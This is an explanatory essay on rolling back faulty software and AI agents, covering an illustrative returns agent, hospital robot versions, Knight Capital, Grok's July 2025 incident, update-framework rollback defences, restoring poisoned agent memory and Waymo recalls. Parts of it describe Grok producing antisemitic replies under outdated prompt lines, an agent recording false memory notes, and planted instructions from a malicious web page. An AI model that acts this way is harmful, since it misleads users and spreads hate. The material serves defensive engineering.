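*Reversible state* is anything the operator can put back exactly as it was, such as a note in the agent's memory, a deleted file that is still in a recovery folder, or a payment waiting in a queue. A *compensating action*, such as a refund, makes up for an effect without erasing it, since the customer was still short of money until the refund arrived. *Permanent effects*, such as a stranger having read a confidential message, cannot be reversed.

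Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle returns. A customer whose lamp arrives scratched should keep it and receive £20. On Monday the shop releases a new version of the agent that refunds the full price of £60, tells customers to throw the lamp away, deletes their photos of the damage, and writes in its memory that scratched lamps qualify for a full refund. The shop notices on Wednesday, after the agent has handled 40 customers this way.

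| Customers | Refund of £60 | Lamp | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Still in the queue | Kept | Cancel the refund and pay £20 instead |
| 5 | Paid | Kept | Ask for £40 back, up to £200 in total |
| 25 | Paid | Thrown away | Leave the refund as it is and accept an extra cost of £1,000 |

Restoring the old version takes a minute and changes nothing in this table. The shop should first pause the payment queue and write to all 40 customers, because more lamps may be thrown away every hour. It can then recover the photos, if its storage keeps deleted files long enough, and remove the false notes from the agent's memory. The old version should start work only after these steps, since it would otherwise read the notes and might go on paying £60.

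The effects also have to be considered together. The £60 refunds were all mistakes when they were made, but the 25 customers who threw away usable lamps on the shop's advice now deserve the full price back. A program that reversed every wrong payment would treat them unfairly.

Restoring the agent's task list can also cause duplicate refunds. If the shop restores Monday morning's list, returns refunded since then will appear unpaid, and the old version may pay them again. To prevent this, the shop can give each refund a permanent number and have the payment service refuse any number it has already processed. The numbers must survive the restoration, or the agent will create new ones and the payment service won't recognise the duplicates.

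An operator can also keep more effects reversible by delaying them. Suppose a faulty agent makes five wrong payments an hour and staff notice after six hours. If payments go out immediately, all 30 have gone. If the system holds each payment for four hours, only 10 have gone, and staff can cancel the other 20. Moving files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them and holding outgoing emails for a few minutes work the same way. However, this also delays correct actions. A four-hour wait hardly matters for a refund but would be unacceptable for an urgent order of medicine, so a person may need to approve actions that are both urgent and irreversible.

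## Restoring old copies without restoring old faults

Restoring an old version also restores the faults that later versions fixed. Suppose version 12 of the hospital robots' software closed a security hole that let anyone on the guest wireless network unlock a robot's medicine drawer. Version 14 then introduced a fault that makes robots get stuck in front of lifts. Staff want to go back to version 11, which they remember as the most stable release.

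| Version | Drawer hole | Lift fault | Can the hospital restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Open | Absent | Only with the drawer repair added |
| 12 | Closed | Absent | Yes |
| 13 | Closed | Absent | Yes |
| 14 | Closed | Present | No, this is the version it wants to leave |

Version 11 would get the robots into the lifts again, but it would also bring back the fault that opens the drawers. The hospital should go back to version 13, or to 12 if 13 has problems too. If it needs version 11 for some other reason, engineers must first add the drawer repair, which creates a version that has never run anywhere.

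### A list of faults by version

To choose quickly, the operator needs a list of which version introduced each known fault and which version repaired it. If version *a* introduced a fault and version *b* repaired it, every version from *a* to *b* − 1 has the fault. The operator can restore any version outside all of these ranges. If the drawer hole first appeared in version 3, it rules out versions 3 to 11. The lift fault rules out version 14, which leaves 12 and 13, along with two very old versions that probably can't operate today's lifts.

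Sometimes the fault ranges cover every version the operator could restore. If version 12 had also introduced a battery fault that version 14 repaired, every version since 3 would have at least one known fault. The operator would then have to build a version without known faults, perhaps by adding the battery repair to 13, or restore the version with the least harmful fault and restrict what the robots do.

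The list depends on accurate dates, so engineers should replay each failed case on older versions before recording when the fault began.

A version with no known faults on record can still lose repairs when it is restored. The drawer repair might be a single setting, and a technician who restores version 13's programs with an older settings file would lose it. If a system has had 40 repairs and a restoration has a 1 percent chance of losing each one, the chance of losing at least one is 33 percent. The operator should therefore run its tests for past faults before a restored version returns to work, just as it would before an update. Each test should have failed at least once on a version known to have the fault, to confirm that the test can detect it.

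### Knight Capital, August 2012

In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its servers ran code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated the loss, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight abandoned in 2003 but left on the servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router, which left Power Peg with no working way to stop, and did not retest the function.

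In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent orders continuously.

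Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router went on trading. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. This rollback spread the fault, because the older software on those servers also contained Power Peg and customers' orders still carried the flag that set it off. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades.

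The older software had been harmless for years only because no order carried the flag. By August the orders had changed, so the software's good record in July was no evidence that it was still safe. Testing the rollback on one server would have shown this, but with losses averaging $10 million a minute, disconnecting the router from the market would have been even better. The SEC found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

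Knight also missed simpler chances to prevent the failure. According to the SEC, a retest in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg no longer counted its trades, and a second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Before the market opened that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

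### Outdated instructions in Grok, July 2025

Old prompts can return in the same way. On 8 July 2025 the Grok chatbot on X posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok's developer blamed the incident on a bad update.

xAI (2025) said the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code upstream of the bot, not the language model itself, and unexpectedly added outdated instructions to the model's input. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning and disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

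To find the cause, xAI removed instructions and compared the results. It blamed three of the 11 lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, these lines led the model to produce more of it. The eight lines xAI didn't blame included one about replying in the user's language.

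xAI deleted the whole set and then tested the repaired system on simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. Those simulations are worth keeping as a permanent test, since the same instructions could return with any later restoration. xAI normally tests each new model together with Grok's prompt before release, but this update altered the instructions without changing the model. Outsiders have only the company's own account of the cause.

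Knight and xAI both left abandoned material where a live system could still use it. Operators need to keep old versions, but they can store them in a separate archive and install them only in full. Reusing a flag or changing a line of code then can't reactivate old material.

### Version floors

An attacker may also restore an old version on purpose. The manufacturer digitally signed version 11 at release to show where the software came from and that nobody had altered it. That signature stays valid after people learn about the drawer hole, so a robot that checks only signatures will accept version 11 from anyone. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes how someone with temporary control of a phone could install an older version of Android and use its known holes to take permanent control.

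A *version floor*, the oldest version a system will agree to install, prevents this. It usually works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each release a security number, separate from its version number, and raises it when a release closes a serious hole.
2. The device stores the highest security number it has accepted, in storage that reveals tampering.
3. Before the device installs or starts any software, it checks the signature and compares the two numbers. If the software's number is lower than the stored one, the device refuses it.
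4. When a new version with a higher number has proved that it works, the device raises the stored number to match.

Suppose version 11 has security number 4 and versions 12, 13 and 14 have number 5. A robot running version 14 has stored a 5, so it rejects version 11 but accepts 12 and 13, which the hospital can safely restore. If the manufacturer had raised the number with every release, the robot would reject 12 and 13 as well, although neither has the hole. The Android Open Source Project ties its numbers to security flaws, increasing them as developers find and fix the flaws.

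Restoring a backup must not change the stored number. If a robot kept it on an ordinary disk, restoring an old backup of that disk would lower the floor too. Some chips therefore record the number by permanently burning out tiny components called fuses. *Verified boot*, documentation from the secure phone software company Copperhead, notes that this can't be undone and that device makers are reluctant to raise the number at all, perhaps because they want to keep testing old releases.

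Users notice a limit on older software versions when something breaks. Android Authority, a technology news site, reported that an update would stop Google's Pixel 10 phones from loading older software. After the update, some owners with a faulty phone might have to install a complete system image by hand to avoid permanently disabling it.

The host of an online model can also set a minimum security number and make its release system refuse any weights, prompts or filters below it. This mainly protects against the host's own staff restoring the wrong copy in a hurry.

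### How The Update Framework and Uptane protect updates

A floor doesn't help a device that never learns of the new version. The Update Framework is an open specification for update systems of all kinds, and its *Security* page distinguishes two attacks. In a *rollback attack*, someone offers a device older files than it has already seen. In a *freeze attack*, someone keeps offering the device the files it already has, so that it never finds out about newer ones. The framework uses version numbers against rollback attacks and expiry dates against freeze attacks.

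Both are in the *metadata*, small signed files that describe the software on offer. Under The Update Framework's specification, a device goes through these steps:

1. It downloads a short "timestamp" file, which the server signs afresh at frequent intervals. It checks the signature, makes sure the file's number has not gone down, and rejects the file if it has expired.
2. The timestamp file gives the number of a "snapshot" file, which in turn gives the numbers of the lists of available software. The device checks that none of these has gone down and that nothing has expired.
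3. It downloads the list it needs and then the software, and compares the software's hash with the one in the list.

Suppose a device has already accepted list 58. If an attacker sends list 57, the device refuses it because the number is lower. If the attacker keeps sending list 58, the device accepts it until the file expires, because the signature is valid and the number hasn't gone down. The attacker can therefore hide an urgent repair for up to a day if files last one day, or up to a month if they last 30 days.

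If expiry times are short and the signing server breaks down for two days, every device in the fleet will report a possible attack. Even when a device detects a real attack, someone who controls its connection can still block the update, so the operator needs a rule for what a robot should do when its metadata has expired. The robot might continue with low-risk errands but stop carrying medicine.

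Expiry dates also depend on the device's clock. An attacker who could set the clock back could make an expired file look current, so Uptane, which adapts The Update Framework to vehicles, requires a car's computers to have a secure way of getting the time.

Attackers can also use version numbers against the fleet. If they break into the server and number a list 1,000,000, devices will refuse the genuine list 59 as out of date. Under The Update Framework, the operator fixes this by replacing the signing keys for the timestamp and snapshot files. When a device receives the new keys, it deletes the old files along with their inflated numbers and can accept genuine updates again.

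These numbers track versions of the lists, not the software in them. An operator can publish list 59 that offers version 11, and devices will accept the old software because the list is new. This makes a legitimate rollback easy, but anyone who can sign lists could also roll devices back. Uptane therefore recommends giving each piece of software a *release counter*, which works like the security number above.

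Uptane also divides the work between two servers. The Image repository holds the software and its signed descriptions, and people manage it with keys they keep offline. The Director is automated and selects what each car should install. The car's main computer checks that both servers give the same size, hash and release counter for a file, and that the counter is no lower than before. An attacker who takes over only the Director therefore can't make the car accept a file with a lower counter. Uptane lets less powerful computers in the car check only the Director's list, so they have less protection.

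### When the floor blocks an emergency rollback

Suppose version 14 fixed a second serious security hole but also introduced the lift fault. Once the robots raise their minimum accepted version to 14, they reject version 13, and the hospital is stuck with the lift fault until a repair arrives. If the manufacturer had not raised the minimum, the hospital could return to version 13, but an attacker could also reinstall it and exploit the hole.

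Some of this conflict is avoidable. Uptane's *Best Practices* recommends raising the release counter only when it is critical that a car never installs anything older. Never raising the counter would permit any rollback, but Uptane advises against this because an attacker who controls the Director could then install any compatible old version.

Another approach is to wait before raising the minimum version a device will accept. Apertis, a Linux-based operating system for vehicles and other devices, recommends allowing rollback after an upgrade only until somebody confirms that the new version works. Applications also wait for that confirmation before converting their settings, so the old version can still read them. If the hospital waits 14 days to confirm, it can return to version 13 during that time, but an attacker can also exploit the security hole in version 13.

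The third approach is to issue the old code again under a new number. Engineers take version 13, add the repair for the second hole, and release the result as version 15 with a security number the robots will accept. Uptane allows this by letting the manufacturer assign a higher counter to an older file. The manufacturer needs its offline keys to do so, which is slower but keeps an automated server from making the decision. IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, describes such numbers as a way to stop malicious reverts that go "against the policies of the relevant authority", which leaves the authority itself able to revert.

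Reissuing old code is also the easiest way to bypass one's own floor. The robots compare only version numbers, so if an engineer signs version 13 without the repair and calls it version 15, every robot will accept it and have the fault again. The tests for past repairs need to run before anyone signs. The fault list should also show that version 15 is version 13 with one repair, or the next reader will assume that it contains everything in version 14.

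An operator can do most of this work before an emergency. Each time it fixes a serious security hole, it can also add the fix to the last stable version, then test, sign and store the result. This takes one extra build and one extra round of tests per hole, but the fleet then has a fallback version that meets its floor, even if the people who hold the signing keys are unavailable. This seems the best option for a fleet of machines that can hurt someone, and it lets the operator raise the floor quickly when attackers are already using a hole.

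### Old checkpoints and deleted training data

Adding a repair to an old version can be much harder for an AI model than for ordinary code, where engineers may only need to copy a few lines from version 12 into version 11. Suppose a developer trained a model in June to stop helping with a certain kind of fraud. That training made small changes to a huge number of weights, and there is usually no simple way to copy those changes into a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the weights) from May. The developer would have to repeat the safety training on the May checkpoint and test the result, which may not behave like the June model. In the meantime, a filter could block the fraudulent requests if they are easy to recognise.

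A developer should therefore record which safety training each checkpoint has had, and choose a fallback made after the latest important repair. The same applies when a training run crashes and engineers restart it from an earlier checkpoint. The restarted run lacks any repair made after that checkpoint, though engineers who remember making the repair may assume it is still there.

Restoring a backup can also bring back data that someone deliberately deleted. Suppose a hospital deletes a patient's records in March and trains a new model without them in April. The February backup of the training data still contains the records, and the February model was trained on them. The hospital can keep a list of deleted record numbers outside the backups and use it to delete those records again from any restored data before anyone uses it. This doesn't change the February model's weights, so the hospital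 would have to keep that model out of service or accept that it may reproduce something about the patient.

Deleting the original data also limits recovery, because nobody can then train the February model again if its weights file turns out to be damaged.

### Finding the last clean copy of an agent's memory

A backup copies errors along with everything else. If a false note enters an agent's memory on Tuesday afternoon and staff notice on Friday morning, the copies from Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday nights all contain it. An operator that keeps only three nightly copies has no clean one left. Operators therefore need to keep copies for longer than faults take to be noticed, which was more than three months for Microsoft's gateway fault in 2026. Keeping nightly copies for a month and weekly ones for the five months before that requires only about 50 copies.

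Uptane advises manufacturers to keep a copy of every file in the Image repository, along with its hash, on a separate offline system. The same practice suits an agent's memory. An operator can use the hash to check that nobody has altered a copy since it was saved, but not whether the copy was clean at the time.

To find out when the corruption began, engineers need a test that reveals it, such as asking the agent where the pharmacy is. They load saved copies into an isolated agent with simulated tools and use binary search to find the first corrupted one, as they would for a faulty release. Five tests are enough for 30 nightly copies.

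Intermittent faults take more tests to rule out. If a corrupted copy gives the wrong answer only one time in five, a single right answer is weak evidence that the copy is sound. It takes 14 right answers in a row to bring the chance of missing the corruption below 5 percent.

Once engineers find the last clean copy and the first bad one, they can compare the two to see which notes changed, then use the logs to trace the false note to its source. The note's date is weak evidence, because an agent that condenses its memory may rewrite an old error under a new date. A log that the agent can only add to, like the one in the *ChronoMem* tool, is more reliable.

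The halving method is reliable only if memory stays corrupted once the error enters it. If the agent corrected the note on Wednesday and picked up the same error again on Thursday, the search may settle on the wrong night, so it is worth testing a few older copies as well. The method also fails for a planted instruction that takes effect only when triggered, because the agent will still answer the test question correctly. If the logs show that the agent read a malicious web page on Tuesday, the operator should go back to Monday night's copy, even if later copies pass the tests.

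The operator must then decide how much to restore. Of the 2026 methods described at the start, *ChronoMem* returns the whole memory to a saved point, while *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* and *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* repair only what the false note affected. Suppose an agent has written 200 notes since its last clean copy, one of them false and six based on the false one. Going back to the clean copy loses 193 good notes. Removing only the seven bad ones loses nothing useful, but it requires a record of what each note was based on. If that record covers only four of the six, two bad notes remain. A careful operator could start from the clean copy and add back only the later notes it can trace to a reliable source.

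If an update changed the format of the memory, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* offers a choice between restoring a snapshot and applying a reversible migration, a conversion that engineers can run backwards. Reversing the migration keeps all the notes written since the update, including any false ones, so it is better suited to undoing a format change than to repairing corrupted memory.

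Operators should practise all this, but carefully, because a drill can leave old data behind. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster recovery test. One of its trading desks was still using that data to generate price quotes when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the trading system involved, but it had no way to test whether its other systems were relying on stale data. If every data set carried a date, software could refuse old data automatically, as a device under The Update Framework refuses an expired list.

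## Checking that a fix worked: software recalls of robotaxis

An operator can install a fix on every machine and still have the problem. Recalls in the United States show this unusually well because manufacturers have to file public reports on what they repaired and when. Waymo has updated all its affected cars to stop them from passing stopped school buses, and later to keep them out of closed freeway lanes, but cars repeated each error after the update meant to prevent it.

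### How a recall works

A recall usually begins when a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect. The manufacturer then has five working days to send NHTSA a *Part 573 report*, named after the part of the federal regulations that requires it. The report describes the defect, the risk, the remedy and the events that led to the decision, and it estimates how many vehicles have the defect. For example, Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June 2026 to recall its driving software because vehicles could enter and drive in freeway construction zones. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dates Waymo's report to 12 June.

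A manufacturer can file a recall report before it has a remedy, but it must amend the report later. In its 17 June version, Waymo promised "software improvements" and gave no dates. In the 2 July version, it explained what the update changed and when the cars received it.

NHTSA then requires eight quarterly progress reports, followed by three annual ones. The usual measure of progress is the *completion rate*, the number of repaired vehicles divided by the number recalled. The rate can stay below 100 percent for years when repairs depend on private owners, but Waymo can reach 100 percent in two weeks.

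The completion rate measures only installation. If an update reaches all 3,000 cars but doesn't change how they drive, the rate is still 100 percent. Waymo's school-bus report mentions "successful validation" of the repair but gives no results, and the company's freeway report doesn't measure the improvement either.

If a problem continues after a recall, NHTSA can open a *recall query*, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. A query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. NHTSA can also compel a company to answer questions during its investigations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, warned of penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

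### The school-bus fault

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company produced a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to Waymo, the new predictions sometimes led the software to classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus. The existing feature then made the car drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm (a folding stop sign on its side) was still extended.

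The feature and the new predictions caused this behaviour together. The feature had already been in the cars, and the new predictions did harm only because the feature acted on them. Testing the predictions without a stopped school bus would have missed the problem.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, in the first event Waymo later linked to the fault, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a traffic ticket for it.

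News footage from Atlanta on the same date showed a Waymo car that had stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and along its other side, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. Given that mileage, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

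In October Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a *hotfix*, an update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November on all 3,067 affected driving systems. The new software prioritizes waiting for a school bus over getting out of its way.

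Waymo does not explain in its report why it fixed the fault with a new release instead of returning to the one from before 20 August. That earlier release had the older feature but, by the company's account, not the fault. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault, but it knew of 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Its Safety Board decided on a recall only on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. When Waymo filed the report on 10 December, the completion rate was already 100 percent.

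### Passings after the repair

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 incidents between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the district's incidents are missing from its list. They may have had other causes, or Waymo may not have known about them.

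In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 incidents came after 5 November, when the company had assured the district that updates were in place. They are weak evidence that the updates failed, because Waymo only began installing them that day and some cars still had the old software.

Later incidents are harder to explain in this way. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes a school official who described a Waymo car passing a school bus on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had finished the repair. Students were boarding, and the bus had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. By mid-January the Austin count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school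 buses were running, which would have worked whatever the cause, but School Transportation News reports that Waymo disagreed.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. It sent a question to the company's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

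The November update could have worked as intended and still not prevented this incident. It changed how the software weighs waiting against blocking a bus, and this car did wait until a person gave it the wrong answer. Preventing a repeat would require better-trained staff, a clearer picture for them, or software that keeps the car stopped while its cameras show flashing red lights.

The same outcome can thus have several causes, and each needs a different repair:

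| Possible cause of a passing | Evidence that would show it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The car still had the old software | The car's version log | Finishing the installation |
| The repair missed some forms of the original fault | The car moved because it concluded it was blocking the bus | A more complete repair |
| The software has a second fault | The car failed to recognise the bus or its signals | A separate repair |
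| A remote worker gave a wrong answer | The log of the question and the reply | Changes to training or to the car's trust in replies |
| A later update brought the fault back | Passings resume with a newer version | Rolling back that update, or repairing it |

NHTSA asked Waymo for most of this evidence in its letter of 3 December 2025. It wanted the exact software version in each incident, the time the car sent a request for remote help, and video of any help it received. It also asked how many stopped school buses each car had ever encountered, because without that number nobody can tell whether a drop in incidents came from better driving or from fewer encounters with stopped buses.

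On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed this investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

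### How many quiet days are enough

An engineer with only Waymo's 12 citations can estimate how long a quiet period must last to show that something has changed. The citations fall within 51 days, a rate of about 0.235 a day. If the repair changed nothing, the chance of seeing none in *t* days is e^(−0.235t), by the formula used above for canaries. That chance drops below 5 percent after 12.7 days, so 13 days without a citation would be unlikely at the old rate.

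Waymo's report lists no related citations from 18 to 30 November, the 13 days after Waymo finished the repair. On 30 November, the day before the 1 December incident, the repair would therefore have passed a test based on new citations.

The test was too easy, mainly because it counted weekends and holidays, when school buses do not pick up students. Two summer months without a citation would be no evidence that the repair worked. The 51 days contain 37 weekdays, so the rate was 12/37, or about 0.32 citations per school day, and the engineer needs ten school days without a citation. If Austin's schools closed for all of Thanksgiving week, the 13 days after the repair included only four school days. Even if the repair did nothing, the chance of no citation in four school days is 27 percent.

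The number of cars on the road also affects the result. If Waymo kept half its cars off the road during school hours, the engineer would have to wait twice as long. A growing fleet, in contrast, can hide an improvement. Waymo recalled 3,067 systems in December 2025, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. If each car met as many school buses as before, an unchanged fault would cause 46 percent more passings a week, so a moderate improvement could look like none. Dividing the passings by the number of buses encountered solves both problems.

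Reports also arrive late. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes a district police official who said that bus drivers had not reported the passings. The district found them when it reviewed video from its stop-arm cameras after the Atlanta incident, and it sends its citations by post. If a citation takes two weeks to reach Waymo, then by day 13 Waymo will have received none for passings after the repair, even if the repair did nothing. The engineer should count passings by the date they happened and wait until the reports for the period after the repair have arrived. Waymo can also search its own driving logs, which is quicker and finds passings that were not cited.

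The old citation rate is uncertain because it is based on only 12 citations. The 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 6 to 21, so the necessary period without citations could be anywhere from 7 to 25 days.

Even a convincing run of days without a citation would show only that the rate had fallen, not by how much. A repair that only halved the rate would have a 22 percent chance of producing 13 such days. To show with the same confidence that the rate had fallen by 90 percent, the engineer would need ten times as much evidence, or about 92 school days (half a school year) without a citation.

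The Austin figures allow a rough comparison from before to after the repair. The district recorded 19 passings in 88 days, or 1.5 a week, and then five more by mid-January. If schools were closed for three of the weeks in between, that leaves about five school weeks, and the old rate would have produced eight passings in that time. At that rate, the chance of five or fewer is 19 percent. The figures are therefore compatible with a repair that had no effect, and also with one that halved the rate.

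Because citations are so rare, an operator should also count something more common, such as each time a car starts to move while a school bus's lights are still flashing, even if the car stops again after half a metre. If these false starts are 20 times as frequent as citations, counting them for one school day gives more evidence than counting citations for two weeks.

The operator can also compare repaired and unrepaired cars during the rollout, as in a canary release, or replay recorded encounters in simulation with both software versions. A replay directly tests whether the known fault is fixed, but it can't reproduce a remote worker's mistake unless the simulation includes the remote workers.

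### What "a majority" can mean

NHTSA treats the number of Waymo school bus incidents it counted as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an account of the agency's filing. The public knows only that more than half happened after 17 November 2025.

This sounds like proof that the repair failed, but much more time has passed since the repair than the fault had before it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the repair was complete. From then until the query opened, there were about 35 school weeks, allowing for holidays. If NHTSA's count covers both periods in full, the share of later incidents would mean the following:

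| Share of incidents after the repair | Weekly rate compared with before |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 70% lower |
| 80% | About the same |
| 90% | More than twice as high |

All three are more than half. The count may also stop earlier than November 2026. If it ended in early March, only about 13 school weeks would follow the repair, and at an unchanged rate, 59 percent of the incidents would come after it. The comparison would also change if NHTSA included incidents from before the faulty release.

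*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports Waymo's claim that it has had no school-bus citations since March. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 passings a week, the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November would have produced about 30 in that city alone, and the chance of none would be practically zero. If the claim is complete, and if school districts still review their camera footage and issue citations as they did in 2025, Waymo's cars now pass school buses much less often.

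The November 2025 repair can't have achieved all of that, because Austin was still recording passings two months later. Later software, new instructions for remote staff or different routes near schools may explain the rest. The public evidence best fits a repair that removed one cause of the passings and left others, some of which Waymo dealt with by spring. NHTSA can check this if it has the software version and the reason for each later incident.

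### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had even more trouble with freeway construction zones. It tried two fixes in 2026 and is now working on a third. One car entered a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, before the five entries there on 19 April. Waymo says it then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn about closures and respond to them. The seven entries in the San Francisco Bay Area followed on 18 May.

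Waymo restricted freeway driving again and prepared the June recall. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and gave those zones priority over other freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may already be in one, and Waymo gave its remote staff more ability to help those cars. Because the remedy aimed to make entries less dangerous as well as less frequent, an investigator would need both the number of entries and the cars' speeds inside the zones to judge it fully.

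The lack of incidents from 19 May to 25 June is not evidence that the repair worked, because most of that period came before Waymo began to install the update, and the company was restricting freeway driving throughout. The count of incident-free weeks should start when the cars return to the conditions in which the fault occurred.

The engineer also has to decide what counts as one event. In the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, 13 cars entered construction zones. If each car counts separately, nine days without an entry would be unlikely at the old rate. But the entries happened on only three dates, and cars that share software tend to make errors together. Counting each date as one event raises the necessary period without an entry to 38 days. Even this is too short, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the 38 days.

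Rivers reports that the documents for a second recall list eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days: eight from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. If no car entered a closed lane in the 98 days from 25 June to the end of September, the June repair would have passed either version of the test before these incidents began.

A later release may have undone part of the repair, or the autumn roadworks may have used layouts the cars had not encountered in summer. Waymo may also have been driving more on freeways. Newer cars may also have been responsible. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November recall covers the fifth and sixth. If most of the autumn incidents involved sixth-generation cars, the June repair may have worked on the cars that received it. An operator should therefore also run its tests for old faults on vehicles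 that were never part of the recall.

The day after the entries of 9 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder. The California DMV acted without waiting for an explanation. On 11 November it changed Waymo's permit to ban its cars from freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will stay until Waymo fixes the problems.

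The DMV had enough reason for the ban because cars were still entering areas where people were working, and it didn't need to prove that the June remedy had failed. When the possible harm is this serious, continued incidents justify a restriction before anyone knows their cause.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that respond wrongly when a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on the remedy for closed lanes and knew of no collisions or injuries from that problem. Until the remedy is ready, the company is relying on a restriction, as it did after the flooded-road incident in April. The second recall followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer's signal before something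 briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished that update on 6 November, so this recall, like the one for school buses, was complete before the company filed it, but whether the update works can only be judged by whether similar incidents happen again.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

A recall remedy is harder to judge when the car has a human driver. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. NHTSA had concluded that the system did too little to stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla's over-the-air update made the warnings more prominent and added checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

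In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query into this remedy, citing crashes of updated cars and the results of its own early tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. A car could therefore count as repaired with that part switched off. By May the agency had identified 20 crashes of updated cars.

That number alone can't show whether the remedy helped, because two million cars will have some crashes even if the remedy works. NHTSA would need to compare the crash rate per mile driven on Autopilot before and after the update, on similar roads. It would also need to follow drivers for longer than a few weeks. People may obey a new warning at first and later learn to ignore it, so the remedy could stop working within months even if the software doesn't change.

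The query was still open in late 2025, two years after the recall. By then Tesla had released many more updates, so testing a current car would no longer show how well the original remedy had worked.

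## Retiring models and bringing them back

Providers also retire old versions of hosted models, usually to free up servers for newer ones. Requests to a retired model fail or, at Google, sometimes go to a different model. Retirement can make a fleet safer, but it removes versions that the operator or its customers may want to go back to.

### From notice to archive

A provider usually retires a model in four steps:

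1. *Notice.* The provider announces a shutdown date and recommends a replacement. OpenAI also publishes the date in a form that software can read, so a customer's program can raise an alarm even if nobody opens the email.
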